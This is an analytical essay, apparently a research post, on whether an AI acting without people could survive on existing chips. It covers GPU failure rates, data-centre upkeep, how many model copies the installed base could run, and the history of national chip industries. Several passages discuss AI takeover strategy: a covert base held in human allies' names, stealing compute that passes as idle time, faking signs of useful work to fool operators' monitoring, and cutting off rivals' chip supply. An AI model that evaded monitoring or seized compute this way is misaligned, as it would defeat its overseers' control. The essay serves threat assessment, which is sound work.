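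The GPU handles a memory fault by replacing the bad row with one of 512 spare rows, and the H100s stayed usable in 92 per cent of cases. At one fault a decade, an average H100 would take thousands of years to use up its spares. But Delta's engineers recorded eight cases in which the swap failed because no spare was left, so a few chips must have had many faults close together. Defective chips like these would probably be the first to fail in an AI's stock.

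Other published figures look much worse, mainly because they count interruptions. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unplanned problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. GPU faults caused 148 of the interruptions and the GPUs' memory caused 72. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, derives an annual failure rate of about 9 per cent from these figures. His result matches

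(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9.1 per cent,

which treats every one of the 220 interruptions as a dead chip. If they resembled Delta's errors, a restart cleared most of them. For this run, 9 per cent is therefore closer to a ceiling than an average, although older chips might fail more often.

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, studied two Meta clusters, with 16,000 and 8,000 A100s, over 11 months. Large jobs had 6.50 failures per thousand server-days on the bigger cluster and 2.34 on the smaller one. These failures include lost network links and unreachable file storage as well as faulty GPUs. The rate on the bigger cluster ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5. A driver bug caused one of the peaks, and a handful of servers with bad network links caused another.

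Kokolis and colleagues separate temporary faults from permanent ones, which require a supplier to repair or replace the hardware. They don't publish the number of permanent faults, but they found that technicians swapped GPUs about three times as often on the bigger cluster, perhaps because its jobs put more load on the chips.

*ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults, cites a much higher figure from IBM, which reported that 2 to 5 per cent of its hardware failed each month and that many of the failures needed repair by the supplier. If the percentages refer to servers with eight GPUs, and each failure destroyed one GPU, the rate is 3 to 7.5 per cent of GPUs a year. If they refer to chips that failed permanently, it is 22 to 46 per cent a year, far above any other recorded rate.

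### Seven years of Titan

Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, ran for nearly seven years, longer than any large cluster of modern accelerators has. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) examines Titan's 18,688 GPUs, a type NVIDIA introduced in 2012. Operators had to rework the machine three times to fix faults in the GPU assemblies and circuit boards.

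*A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reanalyses data on the 19,319 GPUs that ORNL had installed before 2016. Of these, 3,093 failed with memory errors and 1,127 lost contact with the server's main processor. Both kinds of failure often led to replacement. Together they affected 22 per cent of the GPUs, or about 4 per cent a year if every unit ran for six years. Some ran for less time, so the true annual rate was probably somewhat higher.

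The failures were spread unevenly, with many coming at around three and a half years. Engineers traced most of a surge in failures between late 2015 and early 2017 to a resistor on the circuit board in which silver sulphide had formed and broken the circuit. The resistor was a cheap part with the wrong coating, and although the silicon had not worn out, the only remedy was a new GPU. An AI with a large stock of identical chips could lose many of them to a single defect like this.

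Cooling also mattered. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets from below, and *SSH-Net* (2026), a newer analysis of the same data, found that GPUs at the top of a cabinet survived less well than those at the bottom. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, excluded badly cooled chips by looking only at the bottom third of the cabinets, where more than 95 per cent of GPUs were working after three years. After six years, more than 90 per cent of the GPUs in the best positions had survived, compared with a little over 60 per cent of identical GPUs in the worst. These are yearly losses of about 2 and 8 per cent.

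The table puts the records on a common scale, with every rate given per 100 GPUs per year.

| Record | Events counted | Events | Dead or replaced GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100 | Critical errors | about 1,350 | 0.4 |
| Delta, H100 | Critical errors | about 750 | 0.8 |
| Meta, bigger cluster | Failures that ended large jobs | 30 | Not published |
| Meta, smaller cluster | Failures that ended large jobs | 11 | Not published |
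| Meta, Llama 3 run | Interruptions due to GPUs or their memory | 9 | Not published |
| Titan, older GPUs | First lasting failure | about 4 | about 4 |

### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

Shilov's article quotes an unnamed Google architect who gave a much shorter lifetime of three years at most for a heavily used GPU, but Tom's Hardware could not verify who the person was. Goedecke traced the quotation to an anonymous investor's post on Twitter and suspects that it came from a service that pays industry insiders for interviews, which would give the speaker a reason to sound certain. Goedecke also points out that someone who knew Google's actual failure rate could have given it.

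The record of older chips contradicts the claim that GPUs die within three years. NVIDIA began selling A100s in 2020, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said that it had never retired an A100 server. Google has said that some of its own accelerators were still running at full load after eight years. Both companies have an interest in making their hardware look durable, and Amazon may have replaced GPUs inside the servers it kept. But if GPUs died that quickly, a company would have had to replace nearly every A100 it bought in 2020, some more than once.

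New hardware may still be less reliable at first. The first Blackwell racks had problems with overheating, coolant leaks and faulty links between chips, which suppliers spent months fixing. Blackwell has not been in use long enough to show how it ages, and Rubin has only just begun to ship.

### How a stock of chips shrinks

If a fraction *f* of the working chips dies each year and nobody replaces them, the number left after *t* years is

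*N*(*t*) = *N*₀(1 − *f*)^*t*,

where *N*₀ is the starting number. A rate of 3 per cent is close to the better Titan results, 9 per cent is Shilov's figure, and 20 per cent is near the low end of IBM's figure on the pessimistic reading.

| | *f* = 3% | *f* = 9% | *f* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left after 5 years | 86% | 62% | 33% |
| Left after 10 years | 74% | 39% | 11% |
| Left after 20 years | 54% | 15% | 1.2% |
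| Left after 30 years | 40% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Time until half are gone | 23 years | 7 years | 3 years |
| Time until 1% are left | 151 years | 49 years | 21 years |

The formula assumes that old chips fail no faster than new ones. Engineers usually expect a bathtub-shaped curve, with many early failures, a long period with few failures and a rise when parts wear out. Delta's error rate fell tenfold after testing and then showed no clear trend, which fits the first two stages, but the study was too short to reach the third. If 3 per cent of the remaining chips failed permanently each year for eight years, and 20 per cent each year after that, only about 5 per cent would be left after 20 years, compared with the formula's 54 per cent. The table's long-run columns therefore depend on a period for which nobody has data on modern accelerators.

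An AI could stretch its stock by running only some of its chips at a time. If it had 100,000 chips, ran 10,000 and replaced the 9 per cent of those that failed each year, it would use 900 spares a year, and its 90,000 spares would last a century. This assumes that chips in storage don't age, which is doubtful. Sulphur in the air attacks silver contacts whether or not the power is on, so the AI would need to store its spares somewhere dry and clean.

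### Why cooler and slower chips last longer

One cause of wear inside a chip is electromigration. The current in a very thin wire pushes metal atoms along with it, until a gap opens in one place or a lump of metal touches the next wire. Black's equation, which the engineer James Black published in the late 1960s, gives the median time to failure:

*t* = *A* × *j*^(−*n*) × e^(*E*/*kT*).

Here *j* is the current density (current per unit of the wire's cross-sectional area), *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. *E* is the energy an atom needs to move, about 0.9 electronvolts for copper wiring. *A* depends on the wire, and *n* is usually between 1 and 2.

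With these values, a wire lasts about 16 times as long at 50°C as at 80°C. Halving the current density as well, with *n* = 2, makes it last four times longer again, or about 60 times as long in total. Halving a chip's clock speed would roughly halve the current, because the circuits would charge and discharge half as often.

A second cause is dielectric breakdown. The insulating layer under a transistor's gate is only a few nanometres thick, and the voltage across it slowly creates defects until they join into a conducting path. The layer's lifetime depends strongly on voltage. In one common model it varies as the voltage to the power −40, so a 5 per cent cut in voltage makes the layer last about eight times as long. Chips running at lower clock speeds can use lower voltages, so an AI that could accept slower chips would benefit from both effects.

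An AI trying to survive might therefore run its chips at half speed for a very long time. However, Titan's GPUs failed because of corrosion on the board, and Delta's because of memory faults and failures to start up, so the factor of 60 can't be applied to a whole accelerator. Heating and cooling also loosen solder joints and connectors, which Cui and colleagues give as one reason GPUs lose contact with their servers. Switching chips on and off to save power would strain the joints more than running the chips steadily.

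### The building around the chips

A data centre that relies on the grid would lose electricity before anything else, and its accelerators cannot run without it. Grid operators have to match supply to demand constantly, and many power stations need fuel deliveries. Without people, supply would probably fail within hours or days in most of the world, though some hydroelectric plants might run for longer.

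If the grid failed, a data centre's batteries would typically last 5 to 15 minutes, long enough for diesel generators to start. Generators often have one to three days of fuel on site. Even with unlimited fuel, a diesel engine running continuously needs an oil change every 250 to 500 hours, or every ten days to three weeks. Without servicing, the generators would probably break down within weeks or months.

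An AI with its own solar panels, or one that could keep part of the grid working, would still need cooling. If coolant stopped flowing through a 200-kilowatt rack, the chips would have to shut down almost at once to avoid overheating. The table lists typical lifetimes and service intervals from ordinary engineering practice. Operators replace most of these parts before they fail, so the figures are only a guide to what would happen in an abandoned building.

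| Part | Typical life or service interval | Effect of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant and filters | Checks every few months | Corrosion, growth of microbes and blocked channels |
| Evaporative cooling towers, where a site has them | Water treatment every few weeks | Scale builds up and cooling weakens |
| Pumps and fans | 5 to 10 years for bearings and seals | Racks overheat, unless a second pump takes over |
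| Server power supplies | 5 to 15 years | One server or rack shelf loses power |
| Solar inverters and large batteries | 10 to 15 years | Less power, or none at night |
| Transformers | 30 to 40 years | A large part of the site loses power |

Duplicate parts would delay the trouble. Suppose a cooling loop had two pumps and needed only one, and each pump had a 10 per cent chance of breaking down in any year. Without repairs, the chance that both had broken would be

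(1 − 0.9^5)² ≈ 17 per cent after five years, and (1 − 0.9^10)² ≈ 42 per cent after ten.

A site with a hundred such loops would lose its racks gradually over a decade or more. The early losses would probably come from less predictable events, such as a leak, a fire or a damaged roof.

### Project Natick and robot technicians

In 2018, Microsoft's Project Natick team sank a sealed steel cylinder holding about 850 servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands and left the servers untouched for just over two years. Cables from the shore supplied power and data, seawater carried away the heat, and dry nitrogen replaced the air inside. Six of the servers failed, compared with eight of 135 in a similar group on land, so the failure rate was about an eighth of that on land. Microsoft suspected that the nitrogen had reduced corrosion and that having no people around to bump into things had also helped.

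The result suggests that people who visit data centres cause some failures as well as repairing others. But the trial was short and relied on a power grid run by people. It also used ordinary servers, and the whole cylinder could draw about 240 kilowatts, roughly what a single Rubin rack uses. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how long high-pressure liquid cooling would run without maintenance. Microsoft has since ended the project.

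Robots so far do only a few narrow jobs in data-centre maintenance, and people do the rest. Tape libraries have for decades used robotic arms to fetch cartridges, some operators send four-legged robots on inspection rounds, and Microsoft researchers have built prototypes that handle the plug-in optical modules on network cables. Swapping a tray in one of NVIDIA's newest racks is much easier for a robot than finding a leak behind a wall or replacing a transformer that weighs many tonnes.

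How much work the surviving chips could do also depends on how an AI uses them. Kokolis and colleagues project that a single training job on 131,072 GPUs would suffer a failure every 14 minutes, because a fault in any server can stop the whole job. Cui and colleagues estimate that, to stay available 99.9 per cent of the time, a large job needs about 5 per cent more GPUs than it uses, or as many as 20 per cent more if recovery is slower. These spares replace servers while technicians repair them. Without repairs, the spares would run out and the largest jobs would become impractical. An AI that ran many separate copies of a finished model would lose only the copies on the broken servers.

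An AI with its own source of electricity and remote control of the servers, but no robots, might keep a shrinking part of a site running for five to fifteen years, until pumps, power supplies and batteries wore out. This is a judgement based on the lifetimes above, since no one has run the experiment. Robots that could swap parts would extend that period, because most of the parts that wear out first are much easier to make than an accelerator. A workshop with lathes, motors and copper wire could produce pumps, fans and simple transformers, though not the chips that control them. An AI could therefore put off building a fab for decades if it first built or took over much simpler factories.

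## How much the existing chips could do, and for how long

Even if an AI's chips lasted for decades, they would have to do enough work to manage power stations, robots and eventually fabs. Nobody has measured how much work the existing chips could do for an AI acting alone, but researchers track the size of the installed base fairly closely, so a rough range can be calculated.

### The size of the installed base

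Accelerators differ so much in speed that a plain count would mislead, so Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the speed of NVIDIA's H100 as 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales at about 12 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025 and 20 million by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, which would bring the total to about 31 million by mid-2026. Epoch AI also finds that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5 times a year. Companies sold roughly 4 million in the third quarter of 2025, so they probably sold about 10 million in the same quarter of 2026, for a total of 41 million. If installation takes about three months, around 40 million were probably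 in place by the end of 2026.

A count by site gives a similar answer. Epoch AI tracks 99 large data centres whose computing equipment can draw 15.7 gigawatts in total. The five with the most compute hold about 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, and at that density all 99 would hold about 17 million. Epoch estimates that these sites have 46 per cent of the world's working AI compute, which implies a world total of 37 million. This isn't independent evidence, because Epoch gets the 46 per cent by comparing the sites with its own sales data. Its range for that share, 30 to 79 per cent, would put the world total between 22 and 57 million.

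The stock of AI chips is young. If it grew 2.6 times in each of the past two years, chips less than a year old make up about 60 per cent of it, and chips less than two years old about 85 per cent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract retired chips, but the omission is unimportant when the stock grows this fast. Most of the world's AI hardware is too new for anyone to have observed how it ages.

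Peak speed is a poor guide to how well a chip runs a language model, because performance also depends on memory and on the links between chips. So Epoch has built a second index for models that work through long tasks. The Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports that a GB300, a late Blackwell chip, scores eight times as high on this index as an H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100. By this measure, total capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, and Blackwell chips provide about 73 per cent of it, compared with half of total peak speed. These figures are modelled estimates, however, and when Epoch tested the index on a real system, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted output.

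A few companies and one country hold most of the stock. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and 72 per cent of the compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's share at 2.7 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by two methods, one counting chips and the other estimating demand. The largest single site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents, under 4 per cent of the total, and the top five sites together have about 12 per cent. But Epoch AI calculates that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the whole stock takes nearly nine months to double.

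### How many workers that makes

The number of copies an AI could run at human speed is

chips × share controlled × tokens per second per chip × share of time running ÷ tokens per second per worker,

where a token is a word or a fragment of one.

The share of existing chips an AI controlled would depend on how it gained control. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. OpenAI's share of the working stock was then about 11 per cent, so an AI that took over all the chips a leading developer uses might control a tenth of the stock.

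Companies seldom publish how fast their largest models run on a given chip, so the speed has to be estimated. Many large models use only part of their parameters for each token. A model that uses 250 billion parameters per token needs about 500 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. At peak, an H100 could produce 4,000 tokens a second, but it spends most of its time waiting for memory. At an assumed 5 per cent of peak, it would produce 200 tokens a second.

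The least certain input is how many tokens a second an AI would need to produce to match one person's work. People speak at about three tokens a second, but an AI doing a job would also write out its reasoning, check results and start again after mistakes, so the table assumes 5 to 100. The running times come from ChinaTalk, which assumes that China's AI chips overall are busy about 20 per cent of the time and that chips already serving users are busy 40 to 70 per cent of the time.

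| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed base (H100-equivalents) | 40 million | 40 million | 40 million |
| Share the AI controls | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Tokens per second per H100-equivalent | 20 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share of time the chips run | 20% | 55% | 70% |
| Tokens per second per worker | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Copies working at human speed | 16,000 | 22 million | 2.8 billion |

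In the middle case, the chips could run 40,000,000 × 0.1 × 200 × 0.55 ÷ 20 = 22,000,000 copies, which would work as many hours as about 92 million full-time employees.

The low and high cases differ by a factor of 175,000, but each requires the estimates of all four uncertain inputs to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the likely range is about 300,000 to 170 million. Direct measurements would narrow the range further. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, now measures how many coding agents a system can serve at once per megawatt of power, but someone would still have to judge how many of those agents equal one engineer.

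All of these figures assume that the model can do the work. If no copy could diagnose a faulty etching machine, 22 million copies might do no better than one. The middle case has about ten times as many copies as there are people working directly in semiconductors, by Deloitte's 2022 estimate, but most of those jobs involve some physical work, which the copies can't do by themselves.

### Karnofsky's numbers on today's chips

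In Cold Takes in 2022, Karnofsky imagined training a model with 10^30 operations in a year and then running 300 million copies on the same machines. Those machines would equal about 16 million H100s working at full speed, or 40 per cent of today's installed base. So the hardware he pictured for around 2036 already exists, although no single developer has it.

He assumed that each copy needs 10^14 operations a second, which would allow about 20 copies per H100-equivalent, compared with 5.5 in the middle case above. With his figure, a tenth of today's stock could run about 80 million copies instead of 22 million. The two estimates are within a factor of four of each other, but that doesn't make either much more reliable, because both rest on guesses about how much computation human-level work would need.

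Karnofsky's method of counting copies from the training run works poorly today because developers have far more hardware than one final training run uses. Epoch AI put the largest training run it knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is a two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure, and that much compute would run only about 160,000 copies for a year at 10^14 operations a second each. But OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users, and the rest covered experiments as well as training. An estimate from the whole stock of chips is therefore more useful.

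### Failing chips against improving software

Without replacement chips, the 22 million copies would dwindle as chips failed. At the annual failure rates of 3, 9 and 20 per cent discussed earlier, and with no change in software, the AI would have between 7 million and 19 million copies after five years. After 20 years it would have 12 million at the lowest rate and about 250,000 at the highest.

Software improvements could offset these losses for a while. At an annual failure rate of 9 per cent, the AI would need to make its model just under 10 per cent more efficient each year to keep the number of copies constant, or 25 per cent more efficient if the failure rate were 20 per cent. Recent progress has been much faster. Epoch finds that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

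Falling prices overstate the gains from software alone, because some of the fall comes from better chips, which an AI with a fixed stock would not get. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* explains that researchers have to infer efficiency from what competing services charge, because companies don't generally release the figures. Even a single threefold gain from software, with no further progress, would make up for 12 years of chip losses at 9 per cent a year, or five years at 20 per cent.

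The table shows what would happen if the AI managed a tenfold gain within the first five years and nothing after that.

| Chips lost per year | Software | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Unchanged | 19 million | 16 million | 12 million |
| 3% | Tenfold better | 190 million | 160 million | 120 million |
| 9% | Unchanged | 14 million | 9 million | 3 million |
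| 9% | Tenfold better | 140 million | 86 million | 33 million |
| 20% | Unchanged | 7 million | 2 million | 250,000 |
| 20% | Tenfold better | 72 million | 24 million | 2.5 million |

Even at a 20 per cent failure rate, the AI would have slightly more copies after ten years than it began with. After 20 years it would have about a tenth as many, because software gains run out while chips keep failing.

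Finding those gains would also take compute. If an AI divided its chips between research and other work as OpenAI did in 2025, it could run only half as many copies on other jobs while it looked for improvements. It would probably accept that, since a threefold gain would make up for the lost work within a year or two. A harder limit is that a more efficient model may also be less capable. Nobody knows how small a distilled model could be and still run a chip industry.

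### When an AI would need more chips

Whether a shrinking stock would be a problem depends mostly on who else has chips.

If rivals kept buying chips, an AI with a fixed stock would fall behind quickly. If it held 4 million of the world's 40 million H100-equivalents, and the world total kept growing by a factor of 2.6 each year, its share would drop from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent after one year and 0.6 per cent after three, even if none of its chips failed. Software gains would help only if it could keep them from its rivals.

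Chip buying shows little sign of stopping. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* reports that five large technology companies made $230 billion in capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118 per cent more than a year earlier. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, cites an Epoch projection of a tenfold increase in AI chips by the end of 2028. Epoch doubts that such growth can last much longer unless the economy is transformed, because AI investment is already approaching 1 per cent of world output. But even if sales levelled off at 10 million H100-equivalents a quarter, the total would reach 240 million in five years, and the AI's 4 million would be under 2 per cent of it.

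If an AI's opponents, whether governments or other AI systems, could still buy chips, the AI would therefore have a few years at most to win, get chips of its own, or stop everyone else from getting them. Cutting off their supply might be easier than building fabs, since the industry depends on so few suppliers, but it would also cut off the AI's own supply of replacement chips.

An AI with no rivals left would not need to hurry. In the middle case, with a 9 per cent failure rate and no improvement in software, the number of copies would take about 25 years to fall below two million. But the AI would have to be sure that nobody could rebuild a competitor, which would be hard if large numbers of people survived.

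An AI that wanted to use much of the Earth's resources, or to survive for centuries, would eventually need to expand its stock of chips, which would otherwise halve every few years or decades. It would not necessarily start soon, because an AI planning for the next million years would lose almost nothing by waiting 20 years, unless waiting gave somebody a chance to stop it.

### Obstacles to using the stock

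People could cut data centres off from power. Epoch finds large ones in satellite images by looking for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations, and anyone planning a shutdown could do the same. Karnofsky concedes that action against the few areas with most of the servers could drastically reduce the number of AI copies. The concentration of AI compute in the United States would make a shutdown easier, because one government has authority over most of the chips an AI would start with. To replace those chips, the AI would need factories in many countries.

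Karnofsky replies that the AI systems would prepare their own base beforehand. Human allies could rent the servers and buy the land, so that the site officially belonged to people, and by the time anyone grew suspicious, it might be strong enough to make governments hesitate to attack it. The base wouldn't have to be large. A 50-megawatt site, built at the density of the biggest data centres, would hold about 55,000 H100-equivalents and run about 300,000 copies on the middle assumptions. Epoch says it may miss many sites under 100 megawatts. Karnofsky's reply is a good answer to the claim that people could find every copy, but it does little to rebut the claim that they could take away most of them.

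Operators also monitor their chips, and a company paying for scarce accelerators would notice if a tenth of them stopped doing its work. Smaller thefts would be harder to spot. One per cent of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 could run nearly 100,000 copies on the middle assumptions, and its loss might look like ordinary idle time. Karnofsky suggests that AI systems could also fake signs of useful work while using the servers for themselves. A company's own model could run on most of its chips without stealing any, though it would be doing what customers asked. Monitoring could therefore limit what the copies did in secret much more than how many there were.

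Large models need closely linked machines, so a count of all existing chips overstates what scattered ones could do. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 2,000 gigabytes. Holding it takes at least 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, or seven Rubin GPUs, plus more memory for the task at hand. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, points out that long tasks strain this working memory and require fast transfers between servers. Chips that still work may be useless if the links between them fail.

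The survival figures also assume that someone can regroup the working chips. Suppose a model needs all eight GPUs in a server, and nobody can move GPUs between servers. At a 9 per cent annual failure rate, 62 per cent of the GPUs would still work after five years, but only about 2 per cent of the servers would have all eight working. At 3 per cent, about 30 per cent of the servers would. An AI without robots would have to spread its model across several damaged servers, which is slower, or switch to a smaller model.

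Robots that could swap parts would remove most of this difficulty. The newest hardware also has more spare memory. A Rubin rack has about 20,700 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory across its 72 GPUs, enough to hold ten copies of the two-trillion-parameter model, so the model would still fit after many GPUs had failed.

Household graphics cards are numerous, but they would run the same two-trillion-parameter model slowly if they were spread across different homes. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says that factories were making close to 100 million GPUs a year before ChatGPT appeared, mainly for video games. A gaming card typically has 8 to 24 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need about 125 cards of 16 gigabytes. If each step between homes took 20 milliseconds, one token would take two and a half seconds to pass through all the cards. The network could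 work on many tokens at once, but each copy of the model would run about 50 times more slowly than the middle case assumes.

This problem does not arise if, as Byrnes expects, a human-level AI could run on a single gaming GPU. A card with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold a model of around 14 billion parameters at one byte each, or about twice that at half a byte, with some memory left for computation. Models of that size have improved quickly, and the falling price of a given level of performance suggests that they will improve further. If Byrnes is right, the stock of suitable chips in homes would be enormous and almost impossible to shut down. But if a capable AI needs hundreds of gigabytes, the chips that matter are in data centres, and people know how to find most of them.

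## How long countries have taken to build chip industries

An AI with a shrinking stock of chips would eventually have to make new ones, and the longer that took, the fewer chips it would have left. The best evidence of how long it might take comes from the several countries that have tried to build chip industries, although each had advantages and handicaps that an AI might not share.

The table compares six attempts. A country counts as having caught up when one of its companies comes within one generation of the leader. A generation is one process node for processors and one step in capacity for DRAM, usually a quadrupling, such as from 64 kilobits per chip (64K) to 256K. The dates are approximate because companies often announce a new generation long before they can make it in quantity.

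| Case | Start | First volume output | Within one generation of the leader | Money | What came from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | About 1960; VLSI project 1976 | Mid-1960s | About 1980 | About $300 million for the VLSI project, some 40% of it public | Licences, and most machines until the late 1970s |
| Taiwan | 1976 | 1978 | About 2000 | $3.5 million for the RCA licence; about $200 million to start TSMC | A process, training, patents, machines |
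| South Korea (Samsung DRAM) | 1983 | 1984 | About 1988 | Hundreds of millions of dollars in the first years | A chip design, a process, machines, engineers |
| Soviet Union | 1962 | Mid-1960s | Never for long | No reliable figure | Chips to copy, smuggled machines |
| China (SMIC) | 2000 | 2002 | About 2006, then fell back | About $1.5 billion at the start; since 2014, state funds of nearly $100 billion for the whole industry | Engineers from Taiwan, nearly all machines |
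| Japan (Rapidus) | 2022 | Planned by March 2028 | Not yet | $15 billion in state backing | IBM's process, ASML's machines |

### Japan, Taiwan and South Korea

Japan took longer to build a chip industry than the four years its best-known chip project lasted. Its electronics companies had made transistors under American licences since the 1950s and chips since the 1960s. In 1976 the government brought five of them together for the project, which ran until 1980, because it feared that IBM's next computers would leave them behind. It was called the VLSI project, for "very large-scale integration", meaning chips with many thousands of transistors.

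About a hundred engineers from the rival companies shared a laboratory to work on problems they all had, such as growing better silicon crystals and drawing patterns with electron beams. Each company then developed its own products and competed to sell them. The project also gave Japanese toolmakers a customer. Nikon built its first stepper, an early type of modern lithography machine, for the project. By the early 1980s, Japanese chipmakers could buy many of their machines at home and were selling more than half of the world's 64K DRAM. Japan took about 20 years to get from its first chips to this position.

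In 1976 a government research institute in Taiwan licensed a rather dated manufacturing process from the American company RCA, which also trained about 40 Taiwanese engineers in its plants. The institute opened a pilot factory in 1977, and within about a year its yields were better than RCA's. Taiwan took only a couple of years to make working chips, but more than 20 to reach the leading edge.

Taiwan caught up mostly through TSMC. The Taiwanese government and the Dutch electronics company Philips provided most of the money to start it in 1987, when it was about two generations behind the leading chipmakers. TSMC made only chips that other companies had designed, so it could take orders from all of them and learn from each. It had roughly caught up with the leaders around 2000 and overtook Intel in about 2018.

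Samsung was faster. When it decided to make DRAM in 1983, it licensed a 64K design from the American company Micron and a process from Sharp in Japan. It also opened a laboratory in California and hired Korean engineers who had worked for American chipmakers. It had a working 64K chip by the end of the year, about four years after the leaders. The gap narrowed with each generation, and by 1992 Samsung was among the first to develop a 64-megabit chip.

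Because DRAM is a standard product, Samsung had one clear target and didn't need to persuade customers to redesign anything. It kept building factories even though a price collapse in the mid-1980s caused several years of heavy losses. In a 1986 trade agreement, Japan promised the United States that it would stop selling chips cheaply, which raised prices just as Samsung was expanding. The five years in the table slightly understate how long Samsung took, since it had owned a small Korean chipmaker since 1974.

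All three countries bought their first processes from companies that already used them, and learned from people who had done the work. Only Japan went on to make a large share of its own machines.

### The Soviet Union's copies

The Soviet Union created a city near Moscow, Zelenograd, for its microelectronics industry in 1962, only a few years after Americans invented the chip. Soviet officials soon ordered their engineers to copy American chips exactly. The engineers could learn little about how a chip was manufactured by examining it, so they had to work out the process themselves, and by the time they did, American companies were making newer chips. Soviet agents also smuggled in Western machines, but these arrived without the manufacturer's technicians, training or spare parts.

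Soviet factories also had less practice making chips because most of their output went to the military, which needed far fewer than makers of calculators and home computers did. Secrecy kept engineers in different institutes from learning from one another. By the 1980s, Western estimates generally put the Soviet Union about five years or more behind, and the gap in quantity and reliability was probably wider.

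The Soviet bloc's chip industry failed by the standard in the table, but an AI trying to survive might consider it a success. For nearly 30 years, the Soviet Union and its allies made processors and memory with many of their own materials and machines, including lithography equipment from Minsk and from the East German branch of Zeiss in Jena. No other group of countries has come as close to running a whole chip supply chain independently of the rest of the world. But the bloc was never fully independent, and it didn't have enough good equipment for the newest generations of chips. East Germany spent billions of marks on microelectronics and presented a one-megabit memory chip in 1988, but it made only tens of thousands of them before the state collapsed.

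### China and the machines it can't buy

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, began in 2000 with foreign money, imported machines and hundreds of engineers from Taiwan. Its founder, Richard Chang, had already built fabs for Texas Instruments. SMIC was selling chips by 2002 and was only about one generation behind TSMC by 2006. It caught up almost as quickly as Samsung had in DRAM, partly by using stolen trade secrets. TSMC sued it twice over the theft and won settlements both times.

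SMIC then fell behind again. Each new generation cost more than the last, and SMIC had trouble earning enough to pay for it. It reached 28 nm about four years after TSMC. From 2014 the state set up three national funds for the chip industry, worth about 690 billion yuan in total. In 2017 SMIC hired Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC engineer who had also helped Samsung catch up. In 2022 analysts found a 7 nm-class SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine, and a year later Huawei put a more complex one in a phone.

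SMIC made its 7 nm chips with DUV machines, printing the tightest layers in several passes, because the Dutch government has not let ASML sell EUV machines to China. TSMC had made its first 7 nm chips with DUV too, so SMIC knew the method could work. SMIC's next process, which appeared in Huawei phones in late 2025, is denser but falls short of TSMC's 5 nm process. TSMC now makes 2 nm chips, so SMIC is at least two generations behind.

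China is now trying to replace the machines as well. Its toolmakers do well in etching and deposition, but they make only about five DUV lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). Shanghai's SMEE, which started work in 2002, mass-produces only "dry" machines, which have air between the lens and the wafer. SMEE says these have processed more than ten million wafers, according to *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* in Global Times. The Chinese state owns the newspaper, so the claim needs independent confirmation, but chipmakers are clearly using the machines.

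The finest DUV patterns require immersion machines, which have water between the lens and the wafer. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has begun making its own, though only for limited use. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on the Financial Times, reports that the leading Chinese machine contains lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML.

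EUV is much further off. In late 2025 Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that could generate EUV light. TrendForce (2025), summarising the report, says that engineers had assembled it by early 2025 with parts from older ASML machines, and that former ASML engineers reportedly took part. According to Asia Times, Huawei coordinates the project, which involves thousands of engineers at companies and state institutes. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. By August 2026 the prototype had not produced any working chips.

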